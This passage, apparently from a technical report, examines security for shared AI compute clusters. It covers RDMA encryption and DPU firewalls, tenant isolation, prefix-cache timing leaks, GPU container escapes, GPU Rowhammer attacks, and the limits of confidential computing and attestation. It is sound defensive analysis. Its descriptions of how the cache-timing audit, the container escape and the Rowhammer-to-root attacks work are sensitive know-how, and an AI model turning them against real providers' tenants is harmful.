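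The tag does not cover congestion marks or truncation, because switches must be able to mark packets for congestion and cut their contents short when queues overflow. A rogue switch could therefore still slow a job down with false congestion marks, though it could not alter gradients unnoticed. A compromised member could also send wrong gradients, because the tag proves only that the sender had the key.

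### Access rules on a network card

Encryption hides data from outsiders but does not limit what a legitimate member can do. To restrict members, an operator needs rules that apply to RDMA packets, and a DPU can enforce them.

Chen and colleagues' system, Janus, works this way. An ordinary firewall rule identifies a connection by its addresses, ports and protocol, which are the same for an RDMA read and an RDMA write. Janus can also check the queue pair, the type of operation and the memory address, so it can let one server read a particular range of another's memory but not write to it. Each DPU checks every packet that its server sends or receives, so it can drop a forged packet before the packet enters the network.

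Chen and colleagues connected two servers with a 200-gigabit link and loaded 300,000 rules into NVIDIA BlueField-3 DPUs. They compared Janus with unfiltered RDMA and with Bedrock, which puts the rules on switches. Latency here means the delay that 99% of packets did not exceed.

| System | Throughput, training traffic | Latency, training traffic | Throughput, small packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 197 Gbps | 3.64 µs | 121 Gbps |
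| Janus | 195 Gbps | 4.33 µs | 102 Gbps |
| Bedrock | 198 Gbps | 7.06 µs | 19.2 Gbps |

Janus reduced the throughput of training traffic by 1% and added 0.7 microseconds of delay. With small packets, which resembled requests to a database, it reduced throughput by 16%, because the DPU has to make many more checks for the same amount of data. The test used only two servers, so it doesn't show how the delays add up when thousands of GPUs wait for one another.

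Janus also applies each set of new rules all at once. The DPU keeps using the old rules while it loads the new ones into a second table, then switches over. Otherwise, packets could get through while only part of a new policy was in force.

Rules this detailed are easy to get wrong. In the paper's main example, the rule that should let one server read a range of memory has "deny" where it should have "allow". That mistake would only block legitimate work, but the opposite one would expose the memory without breaking anything, so it might go unnoticed. Janus assumes that the DPUs and switches are trustworthy, and it doesn't encrypt anything, so someone who taps a cable can still read the data.

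Inavolu and Hasan's 2026 prototype instead runs the RDMA software on Marvell's OCTEON DPUs, whose hardware encrypts each packet with MACsec. Each server also advertises whether it supports encrypted RDMA, and if a job requires it, Kubernetes places the job only on a server that does. An operator could use this to prevent sensitive jobs from accidentally running over unencrypted links.

The prototype copies data from the server's memory into a buffer on the DPU before sending it, although avoiding extra copies is one of the main reasons to use RDMA. This also puts another plaintext copy of the data in the buffer. The slides include no measurements to support the promised encryption at full link speed, so the evidence on performance is much better for Janus.

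### What NVIDIA's Scale-In adds

In NVIDIA's usual server design, GPU traffic bypasses the DPU, so rules on the DPU do not affect it. In August 2026, NVIDIA introduced Scale-In, which combines its BlueField-4 DPU, software and Ethernet switches. *AI networking adds security* (Albertson, 2026) covered Scale-In in November and described two later additions, both for controlling AI agents rather than traffic between GPUs.

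Scale-In covers the traffic that servers exchange with users, applications and storage. A related feature, Astra, applies to GPU synchronisation. NVIDIA had announced it in January at the CES trade show. Astra gives the DPU a dedicated connection to the cards that carry GPU traffic. The DPU sends the cards rules and encryption keys, and the cards enforce the rules.

This arrangement avoids a bottleneck at the DPU. According to NVIDIA, each group of GPUs in its Vera Rubin system has four GPU network links of 1.6 terabits per second, or 6.4 in total, while the DPU's own link carries 0.8. The DPU could not inspect eight times as much traffic as its link can carry, but it can manage the network cards that handle that traffic. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA BlueField-4 DPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports NVIDIA's argument that, without such control, a provider cannot isolate the GPU network from a tenant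 who controls the server. NVIDIA was promoting its own solution, but if its argument is right, providers who rent out whole servers without Astra or something similar have a gap in their isolation.

Astra makes the DPU a more attractive target because whoever controls it can change the rules for all of a server's traffic. The infrastructure operator keeps that control, so Astra protects tenants from one another but not from their provider.

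The hardware seems to be reaching customers, but Astra's status is less clear. *NVIDIA Adds 1,000x Faster DOCA Security to BlueField-4 STX*, an item on the investors' site Rallies, reported in June that Vera Rubin was in full production. Every Vera Rubin system includes a BlueField DPU, according to ServeTheHome. But NVIDIA's data sheet limits Astra to "select" Rubin platforms, and the company's August post gives no delivery date for Scale-In. At the Hot Chips conference that month, NVIDIA demonstrated the DPU monitoring all the GPU network cards in a running system. ServeTheHome's account of the talk includes bandwidth measurements but no test in which a hostile tenant tried to get past the controls.

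## What separates users who share the same GPUs?

Encrypting the traffic between servers does not protect tenants from each other when their data is in the same server's memory. The table lists the five main ways a provider can separate tenants on a shared server, from weakest to strongest. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and a hypervisor is the software that runs several VMs on one server. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) is an NVIDIA feature that partitions one GPU in hardware.

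| Arrangement | What tenants still share | What one software flaw can expose | Unused capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One serving process | The program, the weights, GPU memory and often the KV cache | Every user's prompts and answers | Almost none |
| Containers | The operating system, the GPU driver and sometimes the GPU | Every container on the server | Little if containers take turns on a GPU; idle time if each has its own |
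| Virtual machines | The hypervisor and the hardware | Every VM on the server | Memory for each VM's operating system; usually idle GPU time |
| MIG partitions | The GPU chip, the software that manages it and the rest of the server | Every tenant on the server, if the flaw is in the shared software | Whatever a tenant leaves unused in its partition |
| A whole server each | The network, storage and control plane | One tenant's data, unless the flaw is in a shared service | Everything the tenant leaves idle |

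The order is only a rule of thumb, because operators can combine these options. Two containers with separate MIG partitions still share an operating system, so a flaw in it exposes both. A VM with a whole GPU to itself shares less hardware than a VM with a partition.

### Shared processes and prefix caches

A model service usually handles many customers' requests in one process, which lets it work on one customer's request while another's is paused. Only the program's own bookkeeping keeps the customers apart, so a bug in the program can expose all of them. For example, a flaw in vLLM let any client on the network read internal requests.

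Customers can also learn about one another when the program works as intended. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as an application's standing instructions. With prefix caching, the server keeps the KV cache from earlier prompts and reuses it when a new prompt starts with exactly the same tokens. The server then processes only the rest of the prompt, so the answer starts sooner. If all customers share the cache, someone can guess how another customer's prompt begins, send the guess and time the response. A fast response suggests that somebody sent the same opening recently.

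Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested whether commercial services were open to this. They controlled both the "victim" and the "attacker" accounts and repeated these steps:

1. The victim's account sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters, each of which is one token. It sends the prompt once, or up to 25 times if the service seems to spread requests over several servers.
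2. The attacker's account, in a different organisation, sends a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending. The researchers record the time until the first token of the answer.
3. For comparison, they also time a completely new random prompt, which cannot be in the cache.

They collected 250 times of each kind. Without a shared cache, the two sets should follow the same distribution. To compare them, the researchers used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

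D = max over *t* of [F_hit(*t*) − F_miss(*t*)],

where F(*t*) is the fraction of responses that arrived within time *t*. F_hit covers the prompts with a repeated opening and F_miss the new ones. A large D means that the repeated openings were clearly faster. The researchers reported caching only if a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

Researchers audited 17 providers in September and early October 2024 and detected caching at eight. At seven of these, all customers shared the cache: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, this sharing was found only for a model that converts text into numbers for search. The caches for OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models were shared only within an organisation, as both companies' documentation stated. The audit can miss a cache. DeepSeek openly kept a separate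 one for each user, but the researchers could not detect it from response times.

This kind of attack can confirm a guess but is a poor way to discover unknown text. Gu and colleagues tried to reconstruct prompts one token at a time and failed. A single wrong token breaks the match, and each attempt puts the attacker's guess into the cache, so the attacker can't check a result by measuring again. Detection was also less reliable for prompts much shorter than 1,000 tokens. The researchers think a known form with a few blanks for personal details might be easier to attack, since the attacker would have fewer possibilities to try.

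Gu and colleagues reported their results to the providers in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its search model before the paper came out. Updating the documentation informs customers of the leak but does not close it. The paper does not report how many providers made each change. The measurements are also two years old, so they are poor evidence about any provider's current practice.

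#### What separate caches cost

Giving each user a separate cache closes the leak completely. Gu and colleagues expect this to preserve much of the benefit of caching, because different users rarely send prompts with the same long opening, but they did not measure how much. The main exception is an opening that an application adds to every user's prompts.

Suppose 100 tenants use an application with 5,000 tokens of instructions, on the 8-billion-parameter model whose KV cache takes 128 KiB per token. A common cache stores the instructions once, in 625 MiB. Separate caches store them 100 times, in about 61 GiB, which is most of the memory of an 80 GB GPU. The loss of speed depends on how often each tenant returns. If a tenant sends *r* requests before its entry expires, the fraction that can reuse the instructions is

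1 − 1/*r*.

With 50 requests per tenant, 98% still benefit. With two, only half do.

A provider could avoid most of this loss by keeping one shared cache for instructions it wrote itself and separate caches for everything customers send. Alternatively, it could delay fast responses so that they take as long as slow ones. Customers would lose the speed, but the provider would still save computing time.

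### Containers with GPU access

A container has its own files and settings, but all the containers on a server use the same kernel, the core of the operating system. Container security therefore depends on the kernel having no exploitable flaws. The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026) describes a flaw that could let a program inside a container gain full control of the server. Working attack code was public in September 2026, before Ubuntu 26.04 had a fix.

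Giving a container access to a GPU weakens its isolation, because the container then depends on software on the server, much of which has administrator rights. For example, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to GPUs, runs setup programs outside the container each time a GPU container starts.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in one of these programs. The program accepted settings from the container's image, which the tenant writes, so a malicious tenant could make it run their own code. The tenant would then control the server and could read or change the data and models of every other customer on it. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity, and a three-line image definition was enough to exploit it. Wiz reported it at a hacking contest in May 2025, and NVIDIA published a fix in July.

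The malicious code arrives inside a container image, so making a server unreachable from the internet does not prevent this attack. The risk is greatest for services that run customers' own containers on shared servers. Wiz had previously used similar escapes to reach customer data at two such services, Replicate and DigitalOcean.

The toolkit has had similar problems before and since. In 2024, Wiz disclosed CVE-2024-0132, which also allowed a container to take over the server. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes a later race condition, in which an attacker can change something after the toolkit checks it but before the toolkit uses it. This could let the attacker run code and gain higher privileges. Red Hat's *Bug 2496027 (CVE-2026-24260)* (2026) dates the report to 1 July and rates the severity as high. NVIDIA fixed each flaw, but the toolkit still has to perform privileged operations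 for images that strangers wrote, so more flaws of this kind are likely.

The GPU driver is a larger target. It runs partly inside the kernel, and every GPU container must communicate with it. On 30 September 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 98 flaws in its display driver, 63 of them high-severity, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). The list covers both Windows and Linux, so no single server had all of them.

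Attackers have now used flaws in NVIDIA's drivers against a cloud provider. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) reports that intruders broke into containers and a hypervisor at NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest cloud companies, and installed malware. NHN Cloud logged the first attempt on 29 November and published a notice on 6 December. It found traces of outside communication with some customers' machines but had not confirmed any theft of personal data. The company has not identified the flaws, so outsiders can't tell whether the September updates would have stopped the attack.

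### Virtual machines

Wiz recommends backing containers with at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualisation. Each virtual machine has its own kernel and its own copy of the container toolkit, so a tenant who exploits either one gains control only of a machine they already rent. To reach other tenants, they also have to get through the hypervisor, which normally offers a guest far fewer functions to attack than a kernel does.

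A second barrier can fail too. The NHN Cloud intruders compromised a hypervisor, although the company has not explained how. *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (The Hacker News, October 2026) describes a flaw that let a program in a VM read the memory of the server beneath it. The flaw worked against live sandboxes at Vercel, a web hosting company. Researchers also used it to run their own code on the server, but only in laboratory tests. Reading memory alone is serious because a server's memory may contain keys and other customers' data. Confidential virtual machines, which encrypt each guest's memory, are meant to limit what such a flaw reveals.

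The drawbacks of VMs depend mainly on how they use the GPU. The simplest arrangement gives each VM a whole GPU, which goes unused while its tenant is idle. NVIDIA's vGPU software lets several VMs share one GPU, but it then becomes part of the boundary between the VMs. The September disclosures included a critical flaw in this software.

### Hardware partitions

With MIG, the GPU hardware enforces part of the separation between tenants. Each partition gets its own processing units and portion of memory, so a busy tenant cannot take another's share. *GPUHammer* (2025), a paper on attacks against GPU memory, explains that MIG divides the memory by channel. Each channel is a path to a separate group of memory banks, so tenants in different partitions never have data in the same bank.

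MIG partitions come in fixed sizes, which wastes capacity. On an A100 with 80 GB of memory, the smallest partition holds 10 GB and the next size up holds 20 GB. A tenant whose model needs 12 GB must take the larger one, leaving 8 GB that no other tenant can use. MIG also doesn't help with models too large for one GPU.

### Attacks on GPU memory

Partitions matter partly because one tenant can sometimes change another's data without exploiting any software flaw. Memory stores bits as small electric charges arranged in rows. If a program rapidly and repeatedly activates one row, charge can leak from a neighbouring row until a bit there flips. Security researchers call this Rowhammer.

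In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Rowhammer to break the barrier between programs on a GPU. That barrier consists of page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory. A program can reach only the locations in its own tables, but the tables are stored in GPU memory, where Rowhammer can change them. The researchers flipped a bit in the attacking program's table so that one entry pointed to another page table. The program could then rewrite its own translations and reach all of the GPU's memory.

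From there, the researchers copied encryption keys and a language model's weights from other programs. They also changed one instruction in a mathematical library, which reduced the accuracy of image-recognition and other models from as much as 80% to zero. They then gained administrator control of the whole server by corrupting data that the GPU driver trusts. This worked even when the server was using its IOMMU, a hardware feature that restricts which parts of the server's memory a GPU can use. An ordinary program on a server with only one tenant could therefore take over that server.

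The researchers demonstrated the full attack on one card, the RTX A6000, with error-correcting code (ECC) switched off. ECC stores extra bits that let the GPU repair small errors. It takes up 6.25% of the memory on such cards and can slow them by up to 10%. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

NVIDIA recommended ECC as the defence after the earlier GPUHammer attack, and it worked for about a year. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) activated the attacking rows much more often and caused about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an A6000 with ECC off, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. With so many flips, several are more likely to fall close together. ECC on these cards can repair one wrong bit in each 16 bytes and detect two, but three wrong bits may look like one, and ECC then repairs the data incorrectly. Even when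 the GPU detects an error it cannot repair, it takes about 10 milliseconds to stop, and the attacker's program can use the altered data during that time. The team took over a server with an A6000 while ECC was on.

The same method can make a card unavailable. With ECC on, it caused an uncorrectable error on the A6000 about once an hour on average, and each error stops the GPU until someone resets it. A reset can take up to 20 minutes in the cloud, so a persistent attacker could keep the card unavailable about a quarter of the time. After nine such errors in one memory bank, the card reports itself as defective.

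The papers report results for these cards:

| GPU | Result |
|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | Bit flips; takeover of the server with ECC off and on |
| RTX A5000, A4500 and A4000 | Bit flips with ECC off; the cloud provider did not let the researchers switch it on |
| RTX 3080 and L4 | No flips observed; the final step, from GPU to server, worked with simulated flips |
| A100 | No flips observed |

#### Are data-centre GPUs safer?

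The researchers caused bit flips only on cards with GDDR6 memory, which is common in workstations. Large data-centre GPUs, such as the A100 and H100, use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has a very different structure and has ECC inside the memory chips, switched on by default. When the *GPUBreach* paper appeared, nobody had demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on a GPU's HBM.

However, the evidence for resistance is thin. *GPUHammer* points out that the built-in ECC may hide single flips, and that it can make the same kind of mistake when more than two bits change. The RTX 3080, a consumer card without HBM, showed no flips either, so the type of memory may not be why the A100 showed none. NVIDIA's notice lists Hopper, the H100's generation, among those that Rowhammer may affect. HBM makes a practical attack less likely today, but the experience with ECC on the A6000 is a reason not to rely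 on HBM alone.

*GPUHammer* concludes that MIG blocks tampering between tenants because the attacker's rows and the victim's are never in the same bank, but *GPUBreach* lists MIG's effect as unknown. Both can be right, since the *GPUBreach* attacker begins by corrupting its own page tables, which might be in its own part of the memory. *GPUBreach* also cites a 2023 study by Zhang, Allen and colleagues that challenged MIG's isolation through the hardware that speeds up address translation.

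For cards with GDDR6 memory, the GPUThor researchers recommend that operators avoid sharing a GPU between tenants, watch the counters that record memory errors, and restrict untrusted GPU programs, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026).

### A server for each tenant

If each tenant has its own servers, a container escape or Rowhammer attack on one tenant's servers exposes only that tenant's data. The intruder can still try to reach other tenants through the network, storage or control plane, so the provider also needs network rules that tenants can't change.

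Tenants also use the same server one after another. Lin, Yan and colleagues cite earlier attacks that recovered web pages and model outputs from data left in GPU memory. So the provider has to erase the GPU's memory, the disks and any altered firmware before the next tenant arrives.

The main cost is idle capacity. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) calculates this cost at Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics company. For writing software with AI, the paper compares paying for Anthropic's Claude with running the open-weight GLM models on the company's own cluster. GLM-5.2 needs at least four B200 GPUs, which the paper prices at a total market rent of $16 an hour.

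| Arrangement, 28 days | Hours charged | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated GPUs | 672 | $10,752 |
| Shared GPUs | 160 | $2,560 |
| Claude, paid by use | – | $8,785 |

Dedicated GPUs cost 4.2 times as much as shared ones because the tenant also pays for the 512 hours outside a standard working month. After including operating costs and the developer's time for fixing faulty code, Peng and colleagues found that shared GPUs were 40.1% cheaper than Claude, while dedicated GPUs were 43.8% more expensive.

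The figures come from one developer. The 160 hours are a billing convention, but the coding agents ran day and night. A department with enough work to keep four GPUs busy would pay much less per developer for isolation.

### Several departments on one cluster

Pegatron chose to share. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that code, database designs and prompts from several departments are together in GPU memory and in the servers' logs. They list these protections:

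- MIG partitions, though not on the GPUs that serve the large model
- separate Kubernetes namespaces with strict network policies
- mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection prove their identity and encrypt the traffic
- access tokens for each developer, with permissions that depend on the developer's role

They also report that prefix caching is on and that the server may reuse cached text across requests, so they conclude that the listed layers have to keep the departments apart. As described, none of those layers separates the departments in the cache.

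MIG cannot separate one department's cached data from another's, because it does not cover the GPUs that hold the cache. Extending it to them would be difficult, since the model's weights take up about 465 GB and are spread over four GPUs. Network policies and mutual TLS control who can connect to the model server and protect the connection, but these developers all have permission to connect. The server could use the tokens that identify each developer to choose a separate cache for each department, but the paper does not describe this. Without separate caches, a developer could time responses to test whether another department had recently sent a particular file or document.

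Sharing within an organisation is less dangerous than sharing on a public service. Gu and colleagues call the risk slight because the organisation decides who its members are. The risk matters more if some departments handle material that others must not see, such as a customer's unreleased product. An attacker inside the organisation might also get more accurate timing measurements than Gu and colleagues did, since an internal network usually adds less random delay than the internet.

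If Pegatron gave each department its own cache, the GLM server could probably still reuse nearly as much text. A coding agent sends the whole conversation so far with every request, so most of the text it can reuse comes from the same developer's session. The server already took 86.4% of the developer's prompt tokens from its cache. Peng and colleagues report no test for leaks between departments, but the company could run one by repeating Gu's audit with accounts from two departments.

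## Can a cluster process data that its operator cannot read?

For the most part, a cluster can process data that its operator cannot read. Confidential computing can hide data from a server's administrators and system software even while the server computes on it. It does not hide data from someone who can attach equipment to the server's memory, or from an intruder who exploits the program that processes the data.

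Without confidential computing, the hypervisor on a rented server can read the memory of every virtual machine it runs, so the provider's administrators can read a customer's prompts and copy its weights.

### From an encrypted machine to a released key

Suppose a hospital wants to run a developer's model on patients' notes, using GPUs rented from a cloud provider. The hospital wants to hide the notes from the provider, and the developer wants to hide the weights. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes this separation between data owner, model owner and compute provider as something the technology makes possible. It takes six steps:

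1. The provider starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has. It also records a measurement, a short code computed from the software that the machine loads. Intel calls its version of this technology TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP.
2. The GPU starts in confidential mode. It measures its own firmware and stops the host from reading its memory.
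3. The GPU and the virtual machine open an encrypted session for the commands and data that pass between them. If the server has several GPUs, they also encrypt the traffic on the links that join them.
4. The processor and the GPU each sign an attestation report containing their measurements. Certificates connect the signing keys to the chip makers.
5. The hospital and the developer check the signatures and compare the measurements with those of the software they expect. They also check that each report includes a random number they have just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
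6. If everything matches, they send the keys that decrypt the notes and the weights, over a connection that ends inside the virtual machine.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a system in which the GPU also withholds its own session keys until attestation succeeds.

The protection depends on the last two steps. If the hospital sent its keys without checking the reports, the provider could start an ordinary virtual machine and read everything. A matching measurement shows only which program started, so the hospital still needs a reason to believe that this program won't send the notes to the developer.

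The GPU needs its own protection because a standard confidential virtual machine protects only the CPU's memory. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) points out that, without that protection, the hypervisor can read weights and results from the GPU.

According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, customers still have to trust AMD, its firmware and the standard encryption methods. They also have to trust whoever houses the running server not to attack the hardware physically. They no longer have to trust the provider's administrators, even those with full control of the hypervisor. They don't have to trust the network or storage either, as long as the software in the virtual machine encrypts whatever it sends out.

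### What the protection costs

In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid measured how much performance confidential computing loses on one server with eight NVIDIA Blackwell B200 GPUs. They ran each workload twice with the same GPUs, disks and model files, once with a confidential virtual machine and confidential GPUs and once with neither. They restarted the server between runs because an earlier test can leave a GPU in a faulty state. One early run without a restart showed a 16% loss for a workload that really loses 2%.

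| Workload | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, modified software | Under 1% as the load varied; up to 6.5% for some lengths of prompt and answer |
| Inference on four GPUs | 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Inference on one GPU, unmodified software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 10–13% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% |

The inference figures are losses in throughput, and the training figures are increases in time per step. Asad and Grunseid put the overhead at about 1–3% for well-configured inference and 30–40% for poorly configured software. They recommend 16-bit numbers for confidential training because the 8-bit run slowed from 14.5 to 18.0 seconds per step.

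The GPUs computed almost as fast with protection as without it. Nearly all the slowdown came from communication between the CPU and a GPU or among the GPUs.

#### A fixed cost for every command

A GPU waits for the server's processor to send it commands, such as an instruction to multiply two matrices. Sending one command took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, because the protected command passes through an encrypted channel. The added delay of about 12 microseconds is the same for long and short calculations, so it matters most when a model writes an answer, because each new token requires many short calculations.

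Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that imitates this work for eight simultaneous requests, with about 181 commands per step. They ran it both with the processor sending each command separately and with a CUDA graph, which records a sequence of commands once so that the GPU can replay all of it after a single command.

| Method | Time per step, unprotected | Time per step, protected | Ratio |
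|---|---|---|---|
| Separate commands | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 2.41 |
| Whole step in one graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 1.04 |

The GPU did the same arithmetic both times, so the difference must come from the number of commands. Asad and Grunseid offer a simple rule:

extra time per step = number of commands × 12 µs.

The figure of 12 microseconds per command is better treated as a minimum. At that rate, 181 separate commands would account for a difference of about 2.2 milliseconds, but the measured difference was 3.7 milliseconds. Asad and Grunseid also call the figure a floor, because they measured about 31 microseconds per command when all eight GPUs were in confidential mode.

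Real serving software cannot yet reach the ratio of 1.04. vLLM splits each step at every attention layer, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, and sends about 185 commands. With eight simultaneous requests, its throughput fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. More simultaneous requests spread the same delay over more tokens, and Asad and Grunseid expect the penalty to fall toward 15%.

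A related delay explains the losses of 34–39%. Serving software normally copies each new token back to the processor while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode this copy holds up the other work, so the GPU sits idle. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker, which eliminated almost all of the loss. As of June 2026, the standard versions of the serving programs did not include this change, so an operator who switched on confidential mode and changed nothing else could easily have seen the worst figures.

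#### Encrypted traffic between GPUs

Software changes cannot eliminate the slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs. On the links within the server, encryption made large direct transfers 11–18% slower and increased the time for a short write from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

How much this slows a model depends on how often its GPUs exchange data. In the multi-GPU tests, the GPUs often split each layer's arithmetic and combined the partial results with an all-reduce. Processing a prompt requires large exchanges, but generating each token requires only small ones, so the percentage loss shrinks as answers get longer. With 1,024-token prompts on eight GPUs, the loss fell from 14.4% for 256-token answers to 1.1% for 2,048-token answers. These were single runs, which vary by about two percentage points. Another single run at the longer length gave 4.8%, and two sets of five runs gave 2.8%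 and 3.6%, so the table lists about 3%.

Using fewer GPUs also helps. On four GPUs, the same model lost half as much to encryption as on eight and still produced 94% as many tokens per second.

The paper's speeds for collective operations do not match the percentage losses it reports, so either the speeds or the percentages must be wrong. It lists all-reduce at 156 GB/s with protection and 185 GB/s without, a loss of about 16%, but reports 10%. It lists all-to-all at 130 GB/s with protection and 149 GB/s without, a loss of about 13%, but again reports 10%.

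The training results fit the larger losses better. If transfers lost 10% of their speed, they would take 11% longer, so even a job that only transferred data could not slow down by 13%. If they lost 16%, they would take 19% longer, and transfers would have to take up about 70% of each training step to cause a 13% slowdown. Neither loss is large enough to cause the 24% slowdown with 8-bit numbers. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training slowdown to encrypted collective operations, but slower short transfers or the overhead per command may also contribute.

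#### What the benchmark leaves out

All these results come from a single server, whereas large training jobs use hundreds or thousands. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which they say would be harder to protect because confidential mode blocks the direct path between a network card and GPU memory. Data has to go from the GPU to its server's memory, across the network to another server's memory, and then to a GPU there.

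In the 64-GPU example, each link between servers carries 31.5 GB per training step, and one GPU's encrypted connection to its own server moves about 10 GB per second. By a rough calculation, one GPU would need more than three seconds of a five-second step to handle the whole transfer. If all eight GPUs in the server shared it, they would need about 0.4 seconds. Protecting the data on the network requires separate encryption, using one of the protocols for RDMA traffic.

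A new standard, TDISP, should eventually let a network card join the protected environment and restore the direct path, but the hardware and drivers Asad and Grunseid used did not support it. NVIDIA says its newer Vera Rubin system extends confidential computing across a rack of 72 GPUs. That would put many more GPUs inside one protected environment, though the largest training jobs would still have to send data between racks.

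The benchmark also leaves out start-up time. Bodea and colleagues measured about 18 seconds to start a confidential virtual machine on a different platform. That would be a serious delay for an AI agent that runs for a minute, though it hardly matters for a model server that runs for weeks.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, so a finding of low performance overhead suits their employer. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives a similar figure, 98% of unprotected performance, but NVIDIA sells the hardware. Asad and Grunseid publish their worst results alongside their best and describe the settings for both, so other people can repeat the tests. They measured only the overhead and did not test whether the protection works.

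### When someone can touch the server

*TEE.fail*, an attack published in October 2025, broke attestation on fully updated servers. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, a general name for protected environments such as confidential virtual machines. The attack uses a device that sits between a server's processor and a memory module and records the traffic between them. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built it for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment.

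The device sees only encrypted data, but the processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory address to the same ciphertext, so an observer can tell when a value repeats. The researchers used these repetitions to work out a secret key while an Intel server was signing with it. This key is used to authenticate the server's attestation reports, and Intel's own checks still gave the server the highest trust status.

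Anyone with the key can sign a convincing report for a machine that has no protection. The researchers ran GPU workloads outside any protected environment and passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting the report of a GPU in a different computer as their own. If the hospital followed all six steps with such a machine, it would send its keys to the attacker.

The researchers also extracted signing keys from a program running in a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server chips, despite a recent feature that hides the encrypted memory from the hypervisor.

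#### The manufacturers' reply

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for the same reason. Intel (2025) cites a 2021 paper in which it had already described the limits of its memory encryption against physical attackers.

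Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) rejects this defence, because physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Each position makes sense for a different kind of customer. The protection the manufacturers promise is enough for a company that trusts its provider's buildings and guards but worries about a rogue administrator or a hacked hypervisor. It is not enough for a company that does not want to trust the provider at all, because the provider always has physical access.

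Intel told the researchers that an update to the processor's internal code cannot change the encryption. An earlier Intel design for personal computers resisted this kind of attack, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory, and Intel wanted to protect up to a terabyte on servers. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix.

#### Proving who has the machine

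Later fixes are meant to establish where a server is, or at least who owns it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) explains that they are needed because an attestation report contains no evidence that the site prevents physical attacks. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, written by an employee of a company that builds on this technology, gives an example. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so a person who ran it on suitable hardware at home would get a report that looked just like one from Google's data centre. Microsoft's Azure cloud, by contrast, already added its own signature when that review appeared.

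Intel's answer is the Platform Ownership Endorsement, a signed statement that the platform with a particular identifier belongs to a named owner. The customer checks that this identifier matches the one in the attestation report. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026) sets out a draft format. Intel has also released a first tool for producing these statements. According to Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, this version extracts the identifiers, which is only one step in the process.

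These statements can go out of date. Intel's software makes them valid for five years by default, and a provider might sell a server long before then. Bronk and colleagues advise owners to choose shorter periods.

AMD offers registered cloud providers their own signing key, which shows that a report came from that provider. Sakurai proposes a more general method, in which any organisation signs certificates for the identifiers of its own chips. The method supports Intel, AMD and Arm designs. In tests on Intel hardware, it added about five milliseconds to an attestation check.

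All these methods make it harder to pass off a server in somebody's garage as one in a guarded data centre, but they do not stop the owner from tampering with the server. A provider that attaches a recording device to its own server can still sign a truthful statement that it owns the server. *Attestable Audit* (2026) therefore recommends a neutral host with no reason to cheat either party, and suggests large cloud providers as candidates because outsiders can rarely get into their buildings.

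An attacker does not always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret behind attestation keys from AMD's older EPYC Milan processors. Customers should check which generation of chip a provider uses as well as who owns the chip.

### When the protected program has a flaw

NEAR AI sells inference inside confidential virtual machines and publishes the software so customers can verify what is running. Its *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes how an intruder gained the ability to run code on one inference server by exploiting a flaw in SGLang, the program that ran the models. SGLang is also one of the two serving programs in the Blackwell benchmark.

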